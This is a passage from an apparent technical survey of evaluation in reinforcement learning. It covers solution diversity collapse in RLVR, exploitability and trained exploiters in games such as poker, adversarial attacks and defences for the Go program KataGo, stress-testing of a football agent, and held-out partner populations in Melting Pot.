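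Indifference alone would not cause narrowing. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, trace it to a feedback loop in training. A solution with a small early lead appears more often among the model's attempts, so it receives more reinforcement and then appears even more often. A solution that has become rare receives little reinforcement, so it can hardly recover.

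Researchers usually look for narrowing with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

averaged over problems. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At large k it shows how many problems the model can solve at all. A problem with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of being solved within 256 attempts, but if training cuts the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the figure is 2.5%. In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that trained models were ahead at k = 1 but that the models they started from had overtaken them by k = 256. Many researchers took this as a sign that training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, at the expense of its range.

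Results from 2026 differ on whether training raises or lowers the share of problems a model solves when allowed many attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write formal specifications for programs, the trained model did better than its starting model at every number of attempts tested. Within 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. The trained model alone solved 33 problems, and the starting model alone solved one. This counts against the claim in the subtitle of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) that every gain at one attempt brings a loss at many, although the loss might appear only beyond 256 attempts.

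Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers run the test. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examined nine publicly available trained models at the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, meaning an early lead followed by a later deficit, and that support was narrow and did not survive correction for multiple tests. The length limit affects the result because untrained models tend to write longer answers and run out of room. In one case, a short limit hid the untrained model's range. The curves did not cross at a limit of 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with support at 32,000.

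The narrowing occurs in some models but not all. With the longer limit and 1,060 fresh competition problems, two models of 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but there was no clear evidence that two models of 7 billion parameters did. Chen Yang also trained four versions of a small model under controlled conditions. All four fell behind at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a version trained by imitating worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

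The losses were also concentrated in a small share of problems. Training improved results on most hard problems, but for 2–3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, the model's answers collapsed to a single repeated wrong one. The starting model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts, for example, and after training it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, that models gain new abilities but continued training on problems they have already mastered masks the gain. Its experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

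Pass@k counts solved problems, not different solutions to the same problem. A model that gives one correct answer a thousand times has a perfect pass@k. Counting the distinct correct answers among k attempts doesn't fully fix this, because the count also rises when the model simply becomes more accurate. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead measure the probability that two correct answers use different solutions:

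$$\text{PCMD} = 1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

Here q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. An automatic checker identifies which solution an answer uses, so rewording an answer doesn't count as a new solution. 1/(1 − PCMD) is the order-2 Vendi score for a kernel that equals 1 for two answers with the same solution and 0 otherwise.

On this measure the evidence for narrowing is much more consistent. Across five kinds of problem and three training algorithms, a 3-billion-parameter model became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. It solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training, depending on the algorithm. Seven leading commercial and open models answered 99.1% of the questions on the three easier levels correctly, with an average PCMD of 0.23, equivalent to about 1.3 equally common solutions. The most varied model under 2 billion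 parameters had a PCMD of 0.57 but answered only 27% correctly. More attempts did not help much. On programming problems with several hundred valid solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found between one and four in 512 attempts.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested a remedy. Their method stores one example of every correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally, however rarely each one turns up. This raised both accuracy and variety at three model sizes, which suggests that the narrowing is not a necessary price of better performance.

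Polychromic objectives build variety into the reward itself. Hamid and colleagues score a set of n attempts together, multiplying the average return R by a diversity measure d, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$f(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(\tau_i)\right)d(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)$$

Because the score multiplies success by diversity, four identical successes score zero, as do four different failures. Every attempt in a set receives the same credit, so an unusual attempt that fails can still be rewarded if others succeed. In two families of small grid-world tasks and a test of algorithmic creativity, the method raised success rates, solved more problems when given several attempts, and coped better with changed starting positions. Those tasks are far simpler than the ones in the dispute over reasoning models. The product also doesn't require the successes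 to differ from each other, so one success and three varied failures can score as well as four slightly different successes.

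## How is it measured whether an opponent can exploit an agent?

In a competitive game, an opponent can learn an agent's tendencies and prepare for them, so predictable behaviour that may be harmless in a puzzle can become a weakness. The agent's return during training may not reveal this weakness, because its training opponents may never have exploited it. Game theorists therefore measure how a policy would perform against the opponent best able to exploit it.

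### Best response and exploitability

A best response to a fixed policy is the policy that earns the most against it. Exploitability is how much a best response wins, after allowing for any advantage that the rules give one side. Take a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and let J(π₁, π₂) be player 1's expected return. The exploitability of the pair π = (π₁, π₂) is

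$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

The first term is what a best response earns as player 1 against π₂. The second is what π₁ earns against a best response playing as player 2. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as the expected return of a worst-case opponent that plays half its games in each seat. When exploitability is zero, neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so π₁ and π₂ form a Nash equilibrium.

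Subtracting the second term removes any advantage a player gets from moving first or second. In 3×3 Dark Hex, a small board game in which neither player sees the other's pieces, the first player can always win, even against a perfect second player. A pair of perfect players still has zero exploitability, because both terms equal 1.

For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player loses with rock half the time and wins with scissors a quarter of the time, for an average score of −0.25 per round.

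| Opponent | Rock-heavy player | Uniform player |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | −0.25 | 0 |
| Always scissors | +0.25 | 0 |

Always playing paper is the best response to the rock-heavy player. If both players use the rock-heavy policy, its exploitability is (0.25 − (−0.25))/2 = 0.25. The uniform player, who chooses each move with probability 1/3, has an exploitability of zero, but it gains nothing on average from an opponent who always plays scissors.

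Papers differ on whether exploitability is the sum of what both players could gain by switching to a best response, or half that sum. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) calls the sum NashConv and half of it exploitability. The rock-heavy pair has a NashConv of 0.5. Rudolph and colleagues halve the sum in their definition but not in an appendix on their software, so anyone comparing figures from two papers should check whether both halve it.

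### Searching the whole game

A program can find an exact best response by working backwards from the end of the game. The tested policy is fixed, so the program knows how likely that policy is to make each move and can work out the opponent's best reply. In games with hidden information, such as cards the opponent can't see, the opponent has to act the same way in all the situations it can't tell apart. Those situations form one information state, and the program weights each of them by how likely the deal and the tested policy are to produce it.

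Kuhn poker is small enough to work out by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. Suppose the tested policy bets with every king, a third of its jacks and no queens. When an opponent with the queen faces a bet, the tested policy has a king three times out of four. Calling loses two chips to a king and wins two from a jack, so it loses one chip on average, the same as folding. If the tested policy bets with every jack instead, the two cards are equally likely and calling breaks even. The best response is then to call, which saves one chip on average compared with folding.

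The program has to repeat this at every information state. That means traversing the full game tree, which is impossible in large games (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate Exploitability*). Kuhn poker has 12 information states, and Leduc poker, a six-card game that researchers often use, has 936. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at at least 1.3 × 10²⁰ for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, even with a restricted set of bet sizes, and at least 2.9 × 10³⁵ for Battleship.

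Rudolph and colleagues made exact computation practical for five games between these extremes, with 6 to 27 million information states each. Four are versions of Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players can't see each other's marks. The fifth is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. Their software stores each player's possible sequences of moves instead of the whole game tree, which takes roughly a thousandth of the space, and generates the payoffs as it needs them. On a machine with 256 GB of memory, the standard research library ran out of memory on all five games. The new software computed a best response in 11 to 47 seconds.

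### What exact measurement showed

Rudolph and colleagues used these games to test the common belief that generic policy gradient methods, such as PPO, do poorly in games with hidden information. These methods simply make rewarded actions more likely, and many papers treated them as weak baselines. When an agent learns by playing itself, its policy can cycle, as if switching from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Researchers therefore developed specialised algorithms for games with hidden information. Some train against mixtures of earlier policies, and others build on counterfactual regret minimisation, a method used in successful poker programs.

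The study compared three generic methods (PPO, PPG and MMD) with four specialised ones (NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD). For each algorithm and game, it tested 50 hyperparameter settings with three seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds so that lucky runs from the first round would not count. The 7,000 training runs took more than 345,000 CPU hours, or about 49 per run.

None of the specialised methods outperformed the generic ones. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, PSRO had only occasional success, and NFSP and R-NaD matched the generic methods in a few cases. One likely reason PPO had looked weak is that earlier studies gave it too small an entropy bonus. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A policy with too little randomness is predictable, so opponents can exploit it in games like rock-paper-scissors.

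The result doesn't show which method is best in general. Four of the five games are much alike, and dozens of variants of the specialised methods went untested. Every run stopped at 10 million steps, although preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms were still improving. The researchers also tuned the methods they expected to lose, a conflict they acknowledge and try to offset by publishing every run. Later work supports the result. Yu and colleagues built a method on PPO that matched or beat earlier ones in exact exploitability, including in two of the same large games. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) found another PPO variant that was less exploitable than standard PPO self-play in most of the games they tried.

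Rudolph and colleagues also argue that much of the earlier evidence came from poor tests, because many papers had reported exact exploitability only for tiny games such as Leduc poker. In these games, an agent meets the same few hundred situations repeatedly, so success depends on getting the probabilities in each one almost exactly right. In a large game, most situations are new, and the agent has to play reasonably well in all of them. An experiment by Yu and colleagues supports this distinction. Replacing R-NaD's update rule with PPO's sometimes made results worse in Kuhn and Leduc poker but improved them substantially in larger games, so testing only on the tiny games could have led a researcher to reject the better version.

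Other papers compared agents by having them play each other. Rudolph and colleagues object that wins can be intransitive (A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A) and that different papers choose different opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the rock-heavy player breaks even against both itself and the uniform player, so a tournament between the two would show no difference, although only the rock-heavy player is exploitable. In the 7,000-run study, however, head-to-head results followed much the same pattern as exploitability.

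### Training an exploiter

When a game is too large to search, evaluators train an agent to stand in for the best response. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy under test, so that it no longer learns.
2. Put a new agent, the exploiter, in the opposing seat and train it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the frozen policy never changes, the exploiter can treat it as part of the environment.
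3. Stop the exploiter's training and measure its average return over many new games.
4. Repeat with other random seeds and keep the highest result.
5. Do the same in the other seat and combine the results.

In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) followed this procedure for Battleship on a 5×5 board and for Goofspiel, a bidding game, with 13 cards. They trained ten PPO exploiters in each seat for 3,000 gradient steps and tested each one over 100,000 games. Every algorithm had ten training runs, so each measurement used 200 exploiters per algorithm.

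Holeček and Lisý's method trains an agent partly on games that it simulates with a learned model. In Goofspiel, the method reduced the estimated NashConv of one algorithm from 0.36 to 0.17. But when the resulting agents played the original ones, the win rates showed no visible difference. Holeček and Lisý trust the exploiters' results more than the win rates, because a match measures strength against one particular opponent.

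Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used exploiters to track an agent's progress at Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on the digits in everyone's hands. They saved copies of the agent during training and trained exploiters against each copy for a million steps. In the three-player game, exploiters earned about 1 unit per round against an early copy but only about 0.25 against later ones. An exploiter that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round.

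The finished agent won 0.17 units per round over 100 three-player hands against people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street. The standard error was 0.15, so it may have been no better than they were. The exploiters had found a weakness that these experienced players did not clearly find in 100 hands. An exploiter can practise against one opponent for as long as its training budget allows, which few human players can do.

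### A weak exploiter makes an agent look safe

No exploiter can earn more on average than the best response, so a trained exploiter's average earnings give a lower bound on exploitability. If an exploiter of the rock-heavy player learns to play paper half the time and rock the other half, it earns 0.125 per round, and the evaluator reports half the true exploitability. An exploiter that learned nothing useful would make the player look unexploitable.

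The error can also reverse a comparison. If agent A's true exploitability is 0.30 and agent B's is 0.10, but exploiters find only 0.05 against A and 0.09 against B, then A looks safer. Holeček and Lisý call their figures a "budgeted lower bound" and compare only agents that faced the same exploiter budget. Equal budgets are a sensible minimum, but they don't guarantee equally accurate estimates, because one policy may be harder to learn against than another.

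The same problem affects tests of defences. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) repeats a known attack on an agent for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Letting agents search ahead before each move lowered the measured exploitability by 21 to 28 points. This shows that search helps against that attack, but a different exploiter, or one trained for longer, might recover some of the difference.

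A high figure is much easier to interpret, because a stronger exploiter could only make the result worse. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) introduced a quick way to approximate a best response in poker and applied it to leading programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in that year's computer poker competition. All of them were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Folding costs half a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 0.75 per hand. Programs that saved memory by treating similar cards as identical lost more than 3 big blinds per hand. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a PPO exploiter learned to beat the policies of every training method tested. It won 94% of the time even against agents from a league, a population that trains by playing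 its own members.

Low exploitability figures need more support. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which covers many-agent games, reports the best result from three exploiters trained with different learning methods. Further training changed none of their results by more than 1%. Using three methods is better than relying on one, but an exploiter can stop improving because it is stuck. Dewey and colleagues tried a network with layers four times as large and found no stronger exploiter, so network size is unlikely to have limited the exploiter, but poor exploration still could have.

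An exploiter has clearly failed if it earns less than a copy of the frozen policy would in the same seat, because a best response can always do at least as well as that copy. An evaluator can also try the exploiter on a game where the exact exploitability is available. Timbers and colleagues did this in small games, where their estimates converged to the true exploitability, before using the method on large ones. Evaluators can now run a much harder version of this test on the five games of Rudolph and colleagues.

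Chance can also make an agent look more exploitable than it is, because the best of ten exploiters, like the best of several training runs, may have scored highest partly by luck. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the standard error of the average payoff is at most about 0.003 over 100,000 games but can reach 0.03 over 1,000. Testing the chosen exploiter again on fresh games removes the bias introduced by selecting the highest score.

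### Attackers that alter what the agent observes

The most extensive evidence on how much the choice of attacker matters comes from attacks on an agent's observations, not from opposing players. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested simulated walking and running robots against attackers that change each number in the robot's observations by up to a small fixed amount. The robot then acts on the false readings. A policy might withstand this kind of attack but lose to an opposing player, or the reverse. But these attackers, like opposing players, learn by reinforcement against a frozen policy, so a poorly trained one likewise makes the policy look more robust than it is.

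Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200 learned attackers per agent. Andam and colleagues used 2,328, of three types (1,296, 600 and 432). To test whether the same attacker settings work well against different defences, they trained agents with six defences and ran the same 432 settings against each. The strongest 5% of settings for each defence, about 22, overlapped little with those for the others. An evaluator who tunes an attacker on one agent and reuses its settings on another may therefore conclude that the second agent is robust when the settings are only poorly suited to attacking it.

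The type of attacker can matter just as much. An agent trained with one of the defences averaged 5,781 points on a walking task without an attacker. The strongest attacker of one type reduced this only to 4,701, while another type reduced it to 1,624. Results varied widely between episodes, but a test with only the first type would have made the agent look much more robust. On a running task, the agent with the highest return when unattacked, 5,666, fell to −89 under its strongest attack. The agent trained with the method that Andam and colleagues propose had a lower unattacked return, 4,781, but still scored 4,111 under its strongest attack.

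They also compare agents by the minimum return or by CVaR, here the average return over the most damaging attackers, because an agent that compared well on mean return did very badly against some attackers. They used the full set of attackers both to choose the final version of each agent and to report its score, so the chosen agents may look somewhat more robust than they would against new attackers.

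Testing six methods took about 8,292 CPU hours per task, not counting the search for good training settings. Andam and colleagues checked whether random sampling could reduce this work. Samples of 7 to 56 settings never produced a stronger attack than the full grid, but larger samples came closer. This fits the probabilities, since a random sample of 56 settings has a 94% chance of including one from the strongest 5%, but only a 43% chance of including one from the strongest 1%.

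If the same holds for opposing players, using the same exploiter settings against every agent, as Yu and colleagues and Holeček and Lisý do, may favour the agent against which those settings work worst. Tuning the exploiter separately for each agent would be fairer but would take much more computation.

### What exploitability leaves out

Exploitability describes only the worst case. It doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find or how well an agent takes advantage of weak opponents. Equilibrium play in poker profits from some mistakes, but it doesn't adapt to a particular opponent's habits. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker agent that adapts by using a record of earlier hands. The agent won more from weak opponents, including some it had not met in training.

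Exploiting an opponent usually makes an agent exploitable too. The rock-heavy player in the earlier example is equivalent to a uniform player who switches to rock a quarter of the time. This earns 0.25 against constant scissors and risks losing 0.25 to constant paper. In poker the trade-off can be much better. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) examines strategies that rely only partly on a prediction of how the opponent will play. Against an opponent who called too often, one such strategy captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. That calculation assumed a perfect model of the opponent. When agents had to learn how 24 opponents played during the games themselves, a method that capped its own exploitability at 0.15 gained an average of 0.209 over equilibrium play. A fixed mixture without the cap gained 0.227, but its exploitability at times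 reached 2.04.

Exploitability is harder to define for agents that adapt, because their policy changes as they play. *SafeAdapt-Poker* freezes everything the agent has inferred from earlier hands, then calculates a best response to how it plays the next hand. The result leaves out what an opponent could gain by first misleading the agent over many hands. The paper measures performance over whole sessions separately.

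The guarantee that comes with zero exploitability also holds only for two players with opposed interests. Suppose three players each show one side of a coin, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If all three toss fair coins, everyone breaks even on average and no single player can do better by changing policy. But if two of them secretly agree to show the same side each round, the third differs half the time and loses an average of 1 point per round. Testing one deviating player at a time would not reveal this. In three-player Liar's Poker, for example, each exploiter faced two copies of the agent, so these tests didn't measure what two cooperating opponents could do to a single copy.

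When players share interests, an agent can fail without anyone trying to beat it. Two drivers are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, because neither gains by switching sides alone. But a driver who keeps left will crash into one who keeps right. Yu and colleagues note that choosing between equilibria is an additional problem outside two-player zero-sum games. Exploitability can't measure whether two agents have chosen the same equilibrium.

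## What did attacks on superhuman Go programs show?

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to compute an exact best response, so researchers have trained exploiters against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began in 2022. The exploiters consistently beat KataGo even though they play at a beginner's level. KataGo is the best-documented case of an agent with very high average strength and a large hidden weakness.

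In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it (its liberties). KataGo learned the game by playing itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how play might continue. Search per move is measured in visits, and at one visit KataGo plays the network's choice.

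### An adversary trained against a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human from about 128 visits. They froze KataGo's weights and trained a much smaller network, the adversary, to beat it. This network started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

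The first version of the study, from November 2022, reported an adversary that exploited the scoring rules. KataGo passed when it seemed far ahead, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. The adversary had left stray stones in KataGo's territory, so that territory didn't count under the computer rules in use. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but failed once KataGo used 32 visits. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

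They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

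### How the cyclic attack works

The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary gradually encircles the ring from outside, then captures it, which usually decides the game. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the adversary began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move until move 189. In games like this, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

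David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network misjudges rings of stones because information about liberties may travel round the ring without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They compared pairs of positions that differed only by one or two stones, moved or recoloured to break the ring. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions. In a control pair, where the ring was broken in both positions, these channels did not stand out.

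This is good evidence that those channels respond to rings, but it doesn't establish that they cause the error, because the two networks already diverged noticeably around layer 21. A stronger test would be to change the channels directly and see whether KataGo's judgement improved. Wang and colleagues leave that for later work.

### More search helps, but not enough

Deeper search corrected some mistakes. The expert selected ten positions in which KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But those games were played against an earlier adversary, which had trained only against modest amounts of search. The final adversary set traps that took more moves to complete. KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in games against the earlier adversary, compared with 8.4 moves in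 games that it lost with ten million visits. In five positions from games lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move every time when given a billion visits.

### Amateurs beat the adversary, and a person learned its attack

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games on the KGS Go server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. The results are intransitive, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. An Elo rating can't represent this cycle because it summarises a player's strength in one number.

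The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on KGS. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional would almost never lose with that advantage. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. Other people later used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

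The adversary transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its new opponents', which may explain part of the drop. Pelrine, by contrast, had learned the general idea and could adapt it to each opponent.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won about 6% of games against the new network without search, and none of 50 games at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits. A test with only the old adversary would have suggested that the defence had worked.

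In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended network, usually starting from an existing adversary. The table also includes the earlier results. Its last column gives the computing power used to train each adversary, including any adversary it started from, as a share of the computing power used to train its opponent.

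| Network attacked | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
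| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo gave away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the old cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits. The new cyclic adversary that beat the May network needed 293 GPU-days of training beyond the adversary it started from, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

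For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, the defended network won most games against all the earlier adversaries when it used at least 16 visits, but it lost to a ninth adversary trained against it. A separate adversary from outside the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the network had gained some protection. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the undefended network when both used 4,096 visits.

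The third defence tested whether the vulnerability came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, using only games it played against itself. It reached roughly top human level at 32,768 visits but was still vulnerable to rings, so convolution can't be the only cause. The result is weaker evidence about how little compute the attack needs, because the network had received very little training by KataGo's standards. The extra training for its adversary alone took about 73% as much compute as training the network itself.

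A different architecture may still reduce the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a network with both convolutional and transformer layers against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary won 24% of games against this mixed network and 70% against a similar convolutional one. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and the earlier defences had also looked good against old attacks. The newly trained adversaries described here attacked KataGo networks only up to the May 2024 one, so their results don't show whether later networks are still vulnerable.

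### Searching for a football team's worst moments

An evaluator can also test an agent without training an opponent, by looking for situations in which the agent plays badly. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They applied a method called MADRID to TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football and had clearly outperformed earlier methods.

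MADRID searches over starting positions for the players and the ball. For each position θ, it compares how a reference policy π_R and TiZero, π_T, each perform against TiZero:

$$\text{estimated regret}(\theta) = V_\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T) - V_\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

V is the average result of four attempts, each counted as 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither team scores within 128 time steps. Positive estimated regret means the reference policy did better than TiZero from the same position. The references were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. MADRID uses quality-diversity search to keep the position with the highest estimated regret for each reference policy and each of 160 areas of the pitch where the ball might start.

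TiZero generally did better than the reference policies from random positions, where the average estimated regret was slightly below zero. From the positions MADRID found, however, the reference policies scored against it about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and failed to tackle opponents who moved slowly with the ball. It also shot from narrow angles instead of moving the ball to a better position first, and it often failed to pass to better-placed teammates.

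These findings are easier to act on than a single exploitability figure because each includes a position that a developer can replay. However, MADRID can place the players anywhere, so some of its positions might never arise in a match, whereas the Go adversary had to reach its winning positions through legal play from an empty board. The highest regrets may also be partly due to luck, as with the best of several exploiters, because each is an average over only four attempts.

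### Does average strength protect against the worst case?

KataGo's strength against good players did not predict how it would do against its worst opponent. The two were related, since more search made KataGo both stronger and harder to exploit. But the mature cyclic adversary did poorly against a very early KataGo network, which was far weaker than the version the adversary had learned to beat. The team's expert reviewed games from the middle of training and found that the early network often made unnecessary defensive moves that happened to save its stones. The early network was not robust either, because an adversary trained against it soon learned to beat it in other ways.

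Opponents that exploit these weaknesses appear to be rare. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited them before their study. For someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, its average strength may matter much more. The rarity of the positions involved also helps to explain the weakness. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, KataGo's developer wrote that rings seldom occur in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn the many forms they can take. Once the attack was public, people could create those positions deliberately.

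The adversary could also query KataGo's network on any position, and it trained on about a million games against an opponent that never adapted. An ordinary opponent has none of these advantages, and the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that they mattered. Pelrine won without access to the network, but he had learned the idea from an adversary that had it. The attack is a realistic threat to a program that anyone can download. It could be much harder to develop against a private system that changes regularly, although an attacker might practise on a similar public one.

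Go may also be unusual, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A single misjudged group can decide a game, and all the programs attacked learned in broadly similar ways. But Go should otherwise favour the defender, because it has fixed rules and a limited set of legal moves, and its programs train against an opponent that is trying to win. TiZero's errors in football are some evidence that such weaknesses are not limited to Go, although they came from constructed positions. Poker provides stronger evidence, given how exploitable its leading programs were in 2016. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a population of strategies, or aiming directly at an equilibrium, might find and remove weaknesses like the one the cyclic attack exploits, but they did not test these methods in Go.

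## Which opponents and partners should an agent be tested against?

KataGo networks trained to resist particular adversaries beat those adversaries but lost to new ones. The choice of test players matters just as much for agents that are supposed to cooperate. An agent trained by self-play has trained only with copies of itself, so its return doesn't show how well it would do with anyone else. If the evaluator trains the test players with the same method, they will probably share the agent's habits, and the test will miss the weaknesses that training missed.

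Agents usually score lower against or alongside unfamiliar players. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that predict what an opponent will do. In a chasing game and a food-gathering game, the methods generally did worse against new opponents than against those from training. The performance gaps between methods also tended to grow when the opponents were more varied, so testing against similar opponents can hide the difference between a good method and a poor one.

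### Separating the game from the players

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) divides a test into two parts. The substrate is the physical game, including its map, objects and rules. The background population is a group of trained players, or bots, that the tested agents have never met. Agents can train in the substrate without limit, but must then play with the bots without further learning. Each pairing of a substrate with a background population is a scenario. Training new bots takes much less work than building a new game, so the first version offered about 85 scenarios in 21 substrates.

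Scenarios also vary in how many seats the bots fill. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, which tests whether they can keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar bots are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to the bots' conventions. A maker of self-driving cars would need both tests, because its cars might be rare on one road and common on another. The score is the average return of the tested agents only. Another mode fills every seat with copies of one agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

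To make a bot, the designer chooses a behaviour and rewards the bot for game events that lead to it. Simple code can then switch between several learned behaviours. In the game Clean Up, for example, players collect berries, which grow poorly unless someone cleans the river. One bot cleans only when other players are cleaning. Each candidate bot plays 10 to 30 episodes so the designer can check that it behaves as intended.

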